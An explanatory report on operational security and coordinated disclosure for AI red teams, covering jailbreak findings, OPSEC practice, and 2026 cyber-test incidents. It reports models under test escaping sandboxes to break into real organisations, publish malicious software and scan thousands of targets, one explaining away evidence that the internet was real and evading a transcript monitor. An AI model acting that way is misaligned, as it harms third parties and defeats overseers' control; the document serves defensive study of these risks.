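# Operational Security and Publication in AI Red Teaming

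## What an AI red team produces and who has a claim on it

An AI red team is a group authorised to attack an AI system to find its weaknesses before hostile users do. The team mostly attacks by typing requests into a model, or planting text where the model will read it, and checking whether the model gives help that the developer meant it to refuse. A finding is what the team learns about a weakness: that it exists, how serious it is, how to exploit it, and what exploiting it yields.

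Several parties want that finding, and they want different things done with it. If the red team publishes, the developer has a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and outsiders can check both the team's claims and the developer's claims about its own protections. But publication can also give a working attack to people who would not have found one by themselves. If the red team works for a government, a detailed report may also show other states what that government can do. Keeping the finding secret avoids those harms, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claims for themselves.

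### The basic terms

The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, which ran military simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, brought the idea into computing, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems.

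Their working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing for flaws, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. They also think the practice has become too narrow. Most AI red teams focus on the model, while a red team in the older sense would also examine the people and organisations around it and question whether anyone should build the system at all. The criticism seems fair, but disputes arise over the narrower findings, because an attacker could quickly use a way past a model's protections, while few attackers would want a memo questioning a project's assumptions.

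Those protections are safeguards, which are measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are part of the model itself, as when the developer trains it to refuse. Others operate outside the model, such as a classifier, a separate program that looks for harmful exchanges and blocks them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls one such system Constitutional Classifiers, and its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes outside testing of that system.

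A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks depend on phrasing that works for one request but fails on the next. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful requests, so whoever has it does not need to find a new one for each question.

Prompt injection is a related attack in which the attacker hides instructions that trick the model into behaviour the system's designer did not intend. Someone using a jailbreak usually wants the forbidden answer for themselves, whereas injected instructions may be in a web page or an email that an innocent user has asked the model to read. The two attacks can overlap. The government testers who worked with Anthropic used prompt injection against the classifiers as a way to get past safeguards.

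### Who does the testing

In-house teams generally see the most, and they answer to the company, which normally controls what its employees find. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company has a Frontier Red Team, which publishes some of its research on a blog, and a Safeguards team, which tests the model on policy topics alongside external experts.

Contracted teams come from outside but work under an agreement with the developer. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may get, depending on the job: model checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. OpenAI says public reports will follow, though Goodfire will report mainly to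 OpenAI's own researchers and publish as well. OpenAI calls the firms independent, but their access comes from the company they are testing. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) points out that developers can limit what such evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations. A firm that finds serious problems therefore has to consider how reporting them might affect its next contract.

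Independent researchers have no contract and typically have the same access as a paying customer. Some work through a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic values these programmes for the number and variety of reports, and relies on specialist teams for subtler attacks. Independent researchers must follow the law, the developer's terms of use, and the rules of any university or employer they belong to. Whether they are authorised depends on the terms of use, so the label "red team" fits them a little loosely.

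Government teams answer to officials and ministers, and they sometimes have more access to the system than any other outsider. Two of these teams are most relevant to what follows.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for risks to national security. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards body. By the autumn of 2026 the government had renamed it; NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new title and its mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the phrase, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident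 Response Practices*.) The agreements cover OpenAI and Anthropic, whose partnerships with the centre date to 2024 according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and since May 2026 also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They let the government test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments even though CAISI's mandate is for unclassified work. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

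UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is CAISI's British counterpart. AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says it works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies make their systems more secure. Its access is also voluntary, and has been extensive. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers before launch, models that ranged from wholly unprotected to fully safeguarded, documents on how the safeguards work and their known weaknesses, and direct access to the classifiers' scores, so that testers could refine an attack as they went. At times the company and the testers spoke daily. CAISI has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of AISI's budget. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to The Straits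 Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Neither institute controls its own access, and it has become unclear whom CAISI answers to. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, it reports to the NIST director, but two unnamed former officials told Associated Press in November 2026 that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report of plans to transfer three senior officials to the White House. By then, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

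AISI had trouble getting models to test before release. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) explains that a later review can still find problems, but AISI misses the period in which the developer can change the safeguards before launch. The Trump administration had also asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but it had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

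Ticong also notes that, weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents across 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Seventeen of those actions involved the previous model, Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that the institute lost access because of this report, and Ticong leaves the reason open. But a tester that depends on a developer's goodwill has some incentive to soften its public criticism, whether or not any tester has done so.

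### Three researchers and a jailbreak

Suppose that three researchers, none of whom works for an AI developer, pay for ordinary accounts on a commercial model. The developer has trained the model to refuse help with breaking into computer systems and has added a classifier as a second safeguard. The researchers find a jailbreak that gets past both and works on most of the cyber requests they try.

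When the red teamers stop, they have a page of notes on their jailbreak method and a folder of transcripts. One transcript contains attack code that looks as though it would work against a widely used program, but they have not run it. They do not know whether the jailbreak works on other companies' models or whether somebody else has already found it.

What they have comes apart into five layers, and they could disclose any one of them while holding back others:

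- existence: somebody can get past the cyber safeguards of a commercial model
- severity: how much harmful help the jailbreak gives, how reliably, and how skilled its user has to be
- the affected system: which developer, which model, which version
- the method: the steps, down to the exact wording
- the output: the transcripts, attack code included

Knowing only that a flaw exists is of modest use to anyone. The developer cannot fix the flaw without more detail, though it can start looking. Users learn not to rely too heavily on safeguards, other developers get a reason to test their own, and a government gets a reason to ask questions. An attacker learns that the search is worth the effort, but a determined attacker probably assumed that already.

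Information about severity is more useful, above all to governments and people who defend computer networks. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's cyber guardrails, and the model beat the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 in computing costs. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister saw the results before the public did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the arm of British intelligence that advises on computer security, then warned organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Organisations can act on that warning without knowing how the model beat the test. The test measured what the model can do and involved no jailbreak, but the same reasoning applies to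 jailbreaks.

The developer uses severity to decide what to fix first, and attackers can use it to decide which of many rumoured jailbreaks to pursue. Severity is the layer that a finder has most reason to exaggerate and a developer has most reason to play down, and outsiders will struggle to tell who is right without seeing more.

The name of the affected system matters most to its users. A company that has built a product on the model can add its own checks or switch to another model if it knows the model is affected. Other developers learn little about their own exposure unless the method also works on their models. The name also saves attackers a lot of guesswork, and the model's developer would often prefer that it be published after the fix.

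The developer needs the method to build a fix and then to check that the fix works. When government testers built a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's safeguards, the company restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind it, rather than patching only that exploit. A severity rating would not have given the company enough detail to do this. Other developers need the method to test whether their own models are vulnerable to it, and independent researchers need it to reproduce the result. Until the fix is in place, though, an attacker probably gains more from the method than any of them.

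Attack methods can be disclosed in more or less detail. Anthropic's public account of the government teams' attacks describes the types of attack but includes no working prompts. Anthropic published it after addressing several of the weaknesses, but while it was still working on a fix for at least one universal jailbreak. So a developer can judge the risk tolerable and disclose that a jailbreak exists, which system it affected and roughly how it worked before everything is fixed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's judgment was right.

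The output from a jailbreak is easy to overlook. A developer can use it to train a classifier to catch similar output, and a government specialist can judge whether it is actually dangerous. Ordinary users get nothing from it. An attacker who has the output may not need the jailbreak, so fixing the model does not undo the harm. If the attack code in the invented case works, it exploits a flaw in another program, and the people who maintain that program also have a claim on the finding, even if they have never used the model.

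One layer can reveal information about another. A skilled reader might guess roughly what the method was from a severity score, a product name and the date of a patch. Withholding one layer therefore protects it less than it seems to, and how much less depends on what is already public.

The three researchers now have a good deal to decide:

- Do they stop testing, or go on until they know how serious the jailbreak is? Going on means producing more harmful output, and possibly breaching the developer's terms.
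- Do they try it on other companies' models?
- Whom do they tell, and in what order? The candidates are the developer, its competitors, CAISI, UK AISI and the maintainers of the vulnerable program, and not all of them may have a reporting channel that fits.
- What do they accept in return? A bounty may come with a condition of silence.
- Which layers do they publish, if any, and how long do they wait if the developer never answers?
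- What do they do if a government asks them to keep quiet?

The people with a claim on a red team's findings may disagree about what to do with them. One may want to publish a conference paper, another may want the flaw fixed quickly regardless of who gets credit, and a third may want the files deleted. Meanwhile, the method for exploiting the flaw may already be on several laptops and in a group chat.

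## Operational security inside a red team

The three researchers could leak their jailbreak before they have decided what to do with it. One might save the notes to a shared folder. Another might ask a question on a public forum that makes sense only if the person asking already has a working jailbreak. Operational security, or OPSEC, is the practice of identifying and protecting information about one's own work that would help an adversary. It covers both kinds of leak, but it grew out of cases more like the forum question, in which an attentive outsider infers a secret that nobody disclosed.

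### Origins in the Vietnam War

American B-52 bombers began attacking Viet Cong positions in South Vietnam in June 1965. A year later the raids were doing less damage than commanders had expected, and the National Security Agency had evidence that the enemy often knew when the bombers were coming. NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), an official history the agency has since partly declassified, is named after the investigation that followed.

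That investigation began in December 1966. American officers doubted that North Vietnam could read their best codes or had enough spies to learn of every operation, which left the possibility that US forces were giving themselves away. The investigators followed each operation from planning to completion and asked what an enemy could have seen at every stage. They examined small details closely because they thought routine paperwork could be as revealing as anything else.

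Air traffic control was one likely leak. A bomber crossing from one control zone to another had to file a flight plan, and controllers then broadcast its route, altitude and times to neighbouring zones. By April 1967, after five months' work and after the military had acted on the team's recommendations, enemy alerts had fallen from 34% of B-52 strikes to 5%, and the average warning had fallen from eight and a half hours to under thirty minutes. The count covers only two enemy radio stations that the NSA had identified, so the enemy may have had other warnings.

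The team also left some leaks alone. Enemy radar could already detect the fighter-bombers on their way to North Vietnam. The investigators considered changing how the refuelling aircraft communicated, but concluded that this would make refuelling harder without shortening the enemy's warning by much.

According to *The National OPSEC Program*, a later official account, the investigators soon realised that the conventional security measures in place in Southeast Asia could not protect critical information by themselves. President Reagan made their method government policy in *National Security Decision Directive Number 298* (22 January 1988), ordering every agency with a national security mission and sensitive activities to set up a formal OPSEC programme. The process has five steps: identify critical information, analyse threats, analyse vulnerabilities, assess risks, and apply countermeasures.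 DCMA, the agency that manages contracts for the US Defense Department, adds a regular check on whether the countermeasures work and treats the process as a continuous cycle.

President Trump issued a newer policy, National Security Presidential Memorandum 28 (NSPM-28), in January 2021. It applies to every executive department and agency, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies are on the hook to increase ‘operations security’ training, education*. Contractors and grantees must also build the OPSEC cycle into their work, according to ODNI's *National OPSEC Program Requirements* (2021), a list of tasks from the office that oversees US intelligence. A red team with a US government contract or grant may therefore have to do so. NCSC's *Operations Security*, a web page from the counterintelligence centre that runs the programme, says that the memorandum is unclassified but that the government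 has not approved it for public release, so outsiders can't easily check its wording.

OPSEC concerns whatever an outsider can observe. Reagan's directive describes its object as "generally unclassified evidence of the planning and execution of sensitive Government activities". OPSEC is easy to confuse with classification, a government's formal decision to restrict particular information, and with ordinary information security, which protects the computers and files that hold information. The enemy in Vietnam did not need a stolen document if a flight notice revealed enough. An AI red team can likewise encrypt every laptop and still reveal its work through a job advertisement or the title of a talk. In practice the three overlap. US agencies may mark unclassified OPSEC information as controlled, and they must coordinate OPSEC with cybersecurity and their insider-threat programmes.

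### The five steps with a jailbreak in hand

The three researchers have no security officer and no budget, but they could get through the five steps in an afternoon.

The researchers start by listing their critical information. ODNI's *Understanding OPSEC* defines this as information that matters to an organisation and could help an adversary, alone or combined with other information. The exact wording of the jailbreak and the transcript with the attack code belong on the list. The name of the model belongs there until the developer has a fix. The researchers can leave off the fact that they study jailbreaks, since it is on their websites. If they include everything, the list won't help them decide what to protect first.

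Next, the researchers consider threats, which ODNI defines as anyone with both the intent and the capability to cause harm. A criminal who wants attack code and someone who sells jailbreaks both qualify. A foreign intelligence service has the capability but probably has no interest in three unknown researchers, though this would change if they started testing for a government. The developer presumably wants to fix the flaw, so it isn't really an adversary. But it could close the researchers' accounts or send a lawyer's letter, so they may want to choose when it finds out.

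To find vulnerabilities in its own security, the team traces the finding through an ordinary week, much as the investigators in Vietnam traced a bombing raid. It discovers four exposures that required no action by an attacker. One researcher's laptop backs up to a personal cloud account. Another researcher has pasted part of the method into a different company's chatbot to tidy up the prose, so a second AI company now has it. The group chat still includes a colleague who left in the spring. The team has also submitted a conference abstract that doesn't name the model but mentions a feature that only one model has.

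Then they assess how likely each leak is, how much harm it would do and how long the danger would last. The group chat could easily leak, which would expose the whole method. A burglary would be just as bad but is much less likely. The method loses most of its value once the developer fixes the model, but the attack code remains dangerous until the maintainers of the other program fix it and users install the update.

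Finally, they choose countermeasures. They start a new chat without the former colleague, turn off the backup, rewrite the abstract, and accept a locked door as enough protection against burglars. Under Reagan's directive, specialists recommend measures, but the manager responsible for the mission decides, because that person also has to get the work done. In a team of three, this may only require agreeing in advance who makes the final decision.

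The same exercise works for other material that red teams hold:

| Asset | Who might want it | How it could leak | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that make up the jailbreak | Criminals, jailbreak sellers, rival researchers | Group chats, cloud backups, other companies' chatbots | Keep the full wording in one encrypted place and use a code name elsewhere |
| Transcripts | The same people, and journalists | Screenshots, reports with too much attached | Share excerpts, with passwords and personal data removed |
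| Harmful outputs | Criminals, hostile states | A colleague forwards a file to get a second opinion | Store offline, and delete when nobody needs them for a fix |
| Test questions | Developers who want better scores, foreign intelligence services | The model provider's logs, public code repositories | Limit copies, and put a marker string in every file |
| Target list | Developers, attackers looking for weak systems | Calendar entries, invoices, project names | Restrict it to the people who plan the tests |
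| Staff identities | Intelligence services, criminals | Author lists, networking sites, conference badges | Publish sensitive work under a team name |

### What the precautions cost

Under a need-to-know rule, people get only the part of a finding that their job requires. One tester might hold the wording of a jailbreak while another grades the outputs without seeing it. Someone who steals one laptop then gets only part of the finding. But the grader can't spot problems with the prompt, and the rule is barely practical for a team of three, because work stops whenever one of them is ill.

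Separate accounts keep test traffic apart from a researcher's ordinary use, and the team can close them quickly after a leak. They don't hide anything from the company that hosts the model, which receives every prompt and may log it. Anthropic runs real-time classifiers on the inputs and outputs of its generally released models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer could therefore discover a jailbreak in its own logs before the red team reports it. A contract can limit who reads the logs and how long the company keeps them, but then the company knows which traffic comes from testers and could treat it differently. Opening accounts under false names would probably breach the terms of use, and it would make good-faith research look like abuse.

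Isolated storage means keeping dangerous files on a machine that has no network connection or at least blocks outgoing traffic. The three researchers can do this with an old laptop and some inconvenience. Isolating a large company's systems takes far more work and money. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). These changes were part of a wider security effort that began in April 2026, in which the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

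Deletion schedules are harder to get right because transcripts are also evidence, both for the developer and for anyone who wants to check the researchers' claims. Deleting files, especially harmful outputs, limits what a thief can find later, but it can also remove evidence that is still needed. In July 2026, Anthropic learned from old transcripts that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, with the earliest cases dating to April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August the company found another case, from January, which it could not have found if it had deleted all transcripts after 90 days. A sensible compromise might be to delete spare copies and extracted outputs early, while one person keeps an encrypted set of the transcripts.

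A marker string is a long, random sequence of characters that testers put in every file of a test set. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it, so that a model doesn't learn the answers. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the test. Marker strings are easy to add, but they depend on developers looking for them, and they fail if somebody copies the questions without the string. They also don't stop people from reading the test.

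Vetting checks whether a person's history or connections make them a security risk. It can be slow, and strict nationality rules could exclude a self-taught foreigner who is the best at finding jailbreaks. It also does little to stop honest people from carelessly revealing sensitive information in conversation.

### What a list of test questions gives away

A government's test questions can be sensitive even without the answers. Suppose a government institute has 200 questions about attacks on ten types of computer system, and 110 of them concern one obscure industrial controller. A foreign intelligence analyst who obtained the list would guess that the government thinks this controller is vulnerable, or has learned that somebody is planning to attack it. If next year's list had 30 new questions on a subject the first list barely mentioned, the analyst would want to know what prompted them.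 Gaps in the list might show what the government has not thought of, and the pass mark suggests how much help a model would have to give before the government considered it dangerous.

Each question might be harmless by itself, but Reagan's directive warns that adversaries can piece together small indicators to discover something critical. The proportions and details are sensitive. Broad categories, such as the priorities that CAISI publishes, reveal much less, and people could guess them without a leak.

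Government testers who send questions to a model on a company's servers reveal those questions to the company. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, which should reduce the exposure. The 1988 directive includes deception among the available measures, so testers can add decoy questions, but someone has to write them and pay to run them. Testers can also withhold the questions and publish only a score, but outsiders will then struggle to interpret it.

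### RAND's levels of protection

How many of these precautions a team needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), sets out five "insight security levels", each matched to attackers of a given capability. The report covers algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, and identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain one.

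Levels 1 and 2 are basic good practice and place little burden on an organisation. Level 3 adds formal rules for labelling data, a programme against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers, and it gives meaningful protection against insiders and organised cybercriminals. Levels 4 and 5 are much more demanding and can involve isolated facilities with shielding against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A company might need government help to reach them. The framework describes what each level would take and leaves organisations to decide which one they need.

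Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means reducing how many devices hold an insight and how many people know all of it. A company can lock a model's weights on a few servers, but one person can give away an insight in a single conversation. The experts they consulted thought that spying on people and exploiting weak internal procedures were highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

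A jailbreak method is much like an algorithmic insight because it is short, a person can remember it, and it may work on several models. RAND's emphasis on people therefore applies well to jailbreak methods. Transcripts and harmful outputs are more like weights because a team can lock the files away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A red team could similarly use level 3 for working attack code and level 1 for notes on a jailbreak that the developer has already fixed.

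The comparison fails in two ways. A company can keep a training technique secret for years, but a red team has to share its finding with someone who can fix the flaw, and the finding's secrecy then depends on the security of the recipient's inbox. A jailbreak can also lose its value within an afternoon if the developer fixes it, so a shielded room is hard to justify for one finding. Government teams have a better case for levels 4 and 5, because they hold many findings at once and their test lists stay sensitive for longer. For the three researchers, reaching level 2 would be a good result.

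### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models under test attacked real organisations. Anthropic later attributed its incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". This use of the term is looser than Reagan's, since the harm came from what the models did and not from what an adversary learned. But the two problems are connected, because the scenarios and the testing firm's name became public after tests that should have stayed private produced attacks on other people's networks.

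Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers generally run these exercises without the usual cyber safeguards, because they want to measure what the model can do. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic had misunderstood the set-up at Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

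Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data from the company behind it. In another, Claude published malicious software in a public code library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

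Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its own models had escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, although it could not at first reach one of them. The other two had not noticed anything. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the three incidents and the January case. By then it had notified everyone affected.

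Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm believed the fictional company name was unused and had missed a little-known domain, which several of its customers' models then targeted. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests. The firm often has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, and that monitoring is difficult because the log of a cyber test is full of attacks that the tester wanted. The point about monitoring seems fair, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked the connection before the tests began. Anthropic concedes that such a check would have helped.

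The British case had a different cause, because UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. In 122 runs from 25 to 28 July, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute was running with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. General monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August.

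Anthropic and Irregular disagree about how much the models' behaviour mattered. Irregular sees nothing particularly notable in what any one model did, since the real website was easy to break into. In July, Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure, but after more analysis it concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so on either account, isolation is the first job for a red team that wants to avoid repeating them.

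Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new practices for every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default the test environment has no internet access, and testers verify this before each evaluation. They first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision. They also confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent that gets stuck is more likely to look for targets elsewhere. Anthropic's own prompts had made a false statement about the environment. It now wants prompts to give an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet". A monitor must watch the run and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

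Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants testers to recheck fictional names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Irregular thinks companies should agree on rules for sharing transcripts before an incident, which seems wise because the transcripts may contain a victim's passwords.

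Cutting off internet access may not be enough, since OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that block actions during a run worked reliably. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

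The three researchers face a smaller version of the problem with their attack code. To test whether it works, they would have to run it against their own copy of the program, on a machine with no connection to anything else. If an AI agent runs the test, it will need a connection to its model, and the researchers will have to make sure the agent can't reach anything else.

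## Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws

Once the three researchers know whether their attack code works, they need to tell somebody who can act on it. People who find flaws in ordinary software have had a routine for this for decades, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. AI developers have adopted parts of this routine, and much of the current debate is about the parts they left out.

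### How it works in software

Suppose a researcher finds that a file-sharing program lets strangers read other people's documents. The usual steps are:

1. Report: the researcher writes privately to the vendor, meaning the company or group of volunteers that makes the program, and explains how to trigger the flaw.
2. Acknowledgement: the vendor confirms that somebody has read the report.
3. Reproduction: the vendor follows the researcher's steps on its own copy and checks that strangers really can read the documents.
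4. Fix: the vendor changes the code and tests the change.
5. Embargo: both sides keep quiet while this goes on, and sometimes for a few weeks afterwards so that users can install the new version.
6. Publication: the researcher or the vendor publishes the details. Users learn why they should update, and other programmers learn to avoid the mistake.

A researcher can go to a coordinator when a flaw in shared code affects many vendors or when a vendor never answers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988. It takes reports, coordinates fixes among the affected vendors and helps to arrange an embargo that ends with a public advisory. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that no single vendor can suppress a flaw indefinitely when a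 coordinator is involved.

Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor a limited time to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, as a compromise between two simpler policies. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately. Users can switch the program off that day and the vendor can't stall, but attackers learn of the flaw before anyone has a fix. Under non-disclosure, the finder never publishes, so attackers learn nothing from the finder. However, they may discover the flaw themselves, and the vendor has little reason to hurry.

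Researchers commonly give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to allow up to 90 days for a fix and then another 30 for users to install it. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Its limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

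Project Zero's reasons all involve large language models. Attackers who use them find flaws faster, so one may well discover the same flaw during the embargo. Attackers can also use them to work backwards from a patch to an attack almost at once, so an extra month of secrecy after the patch protects few people. The team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year, which leaves it no time to negotiate over each one.

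Anthropic is making a similar change for flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. From 1 January 2027, it will aim to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45 days, or sooner if a patch comes out, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to take the flaw to an outside coordinator.

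Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared having to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones reported by other people. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thinks maintainers will eventually burn out and give up, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic answers that models can now help write the fixes too. That is probably true for some flaws, but a volunteer still has to check the fix and release it.

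### What changes with AI

The third step, reproduction, is the first to cause trouble. The file-sharing flaw works every time, but a model can refuse a request one day and answer it the next. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in five and the developer tries it five times. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five fail, and the developer may close an accurate report. The developer would need 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

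A useful report therefore gives the success rate and the number of attempts, and identifies the system precisely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, while most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Because attacks don't work every time, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts cases in which an attacker's text takes over an AI agent only if the takeover works at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. This threshold keeps the workload manageable, but it excludes an attack that works four times in ten, even though a real attacker can simply try again.

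Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than those in conventional software. If a line of code lets strangers read documents, a programmer can rewrite it. A model learns its behaviour from data, so its flaws are often harder to identify precisely, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed, although they can be easy to exploit. The developer might retrain the model or train a classifier to recognise the jailbreak. Either fix may block the reported wording but miss a slightly different one. A broader fix may stop both wordings but also block a student's harmless question. When Anthropic set the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it deliberately included a safety margin that blocks some benign requests.

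People disagree about how often a proper fix is possible. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that allows a higher rating when no fix is likely soon, so it evidently expects that some jailbreaks won't be fixed quickly.

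An embargo that lasts "until it is fixed" is reasonable for the file-sharing flaw. For a jailbreak, that could mean until the day one phrasing stops working, or it could mean forever. A fixed number of days at least gives both sides the same end date.

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over most software vendors, because a fix reaches every user at once without anyone having to install it. But if people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't fix their copies.

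Disclosure is also difficult because one technique may work on several companies' models. If the finder publishes once developer A has fixed its model, developer B's model is exposed. Software has this problem too, which is a large part of why CERT/CC exists. But software vendors can check whether their products contain the shared code, whereas the only way to learn whether another model has the same weakness is usually to attack it. Companies also build models into their own products, often without saying which model they use, so there may be no complete list of people to warn. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* made an early case for a process through which developers would tell each other about risks and remedies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has since brokered an agreement for its members to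 share such information.

Finally, the people in danger may not be users of the flawed product. Users of the file-sharing program can update it or delete it once they hear about the flaw. If somebody gets help with a chemical weapon from a jailbroken model, the victims may never have used an AI model, and publication gives them no way to protect themselves. Ordinary software flaws can also hurt bystanders, for instance when a company loses its customers' records, but somebody can usually install the patch on their behalf.

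The usual argument for disclosure deadlines is weaker for jailbreaks than for software flaws. The threat of publication makes a software vendor work faster, and publishing an unfixed flaw is tolerable partly because users can defend themselves. A deadline may put similar pressure on an AI developer, but if the jailbreak is published unfixed, third parties bear most of the risk.

### Proposals for an AI version

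In 2024, researchers proposed adapting the software industry's disclosure process to AI under the name Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They preferred "flaw" to "vulnerability", which by its standard security definition is a weakness that somebody can exploit. "Flaw" covers any unexpected behaviour outside what the designers intended, even when nobody is attacking the model. For example, a model has a flaw if it gives bad medical advice to an honest patient.

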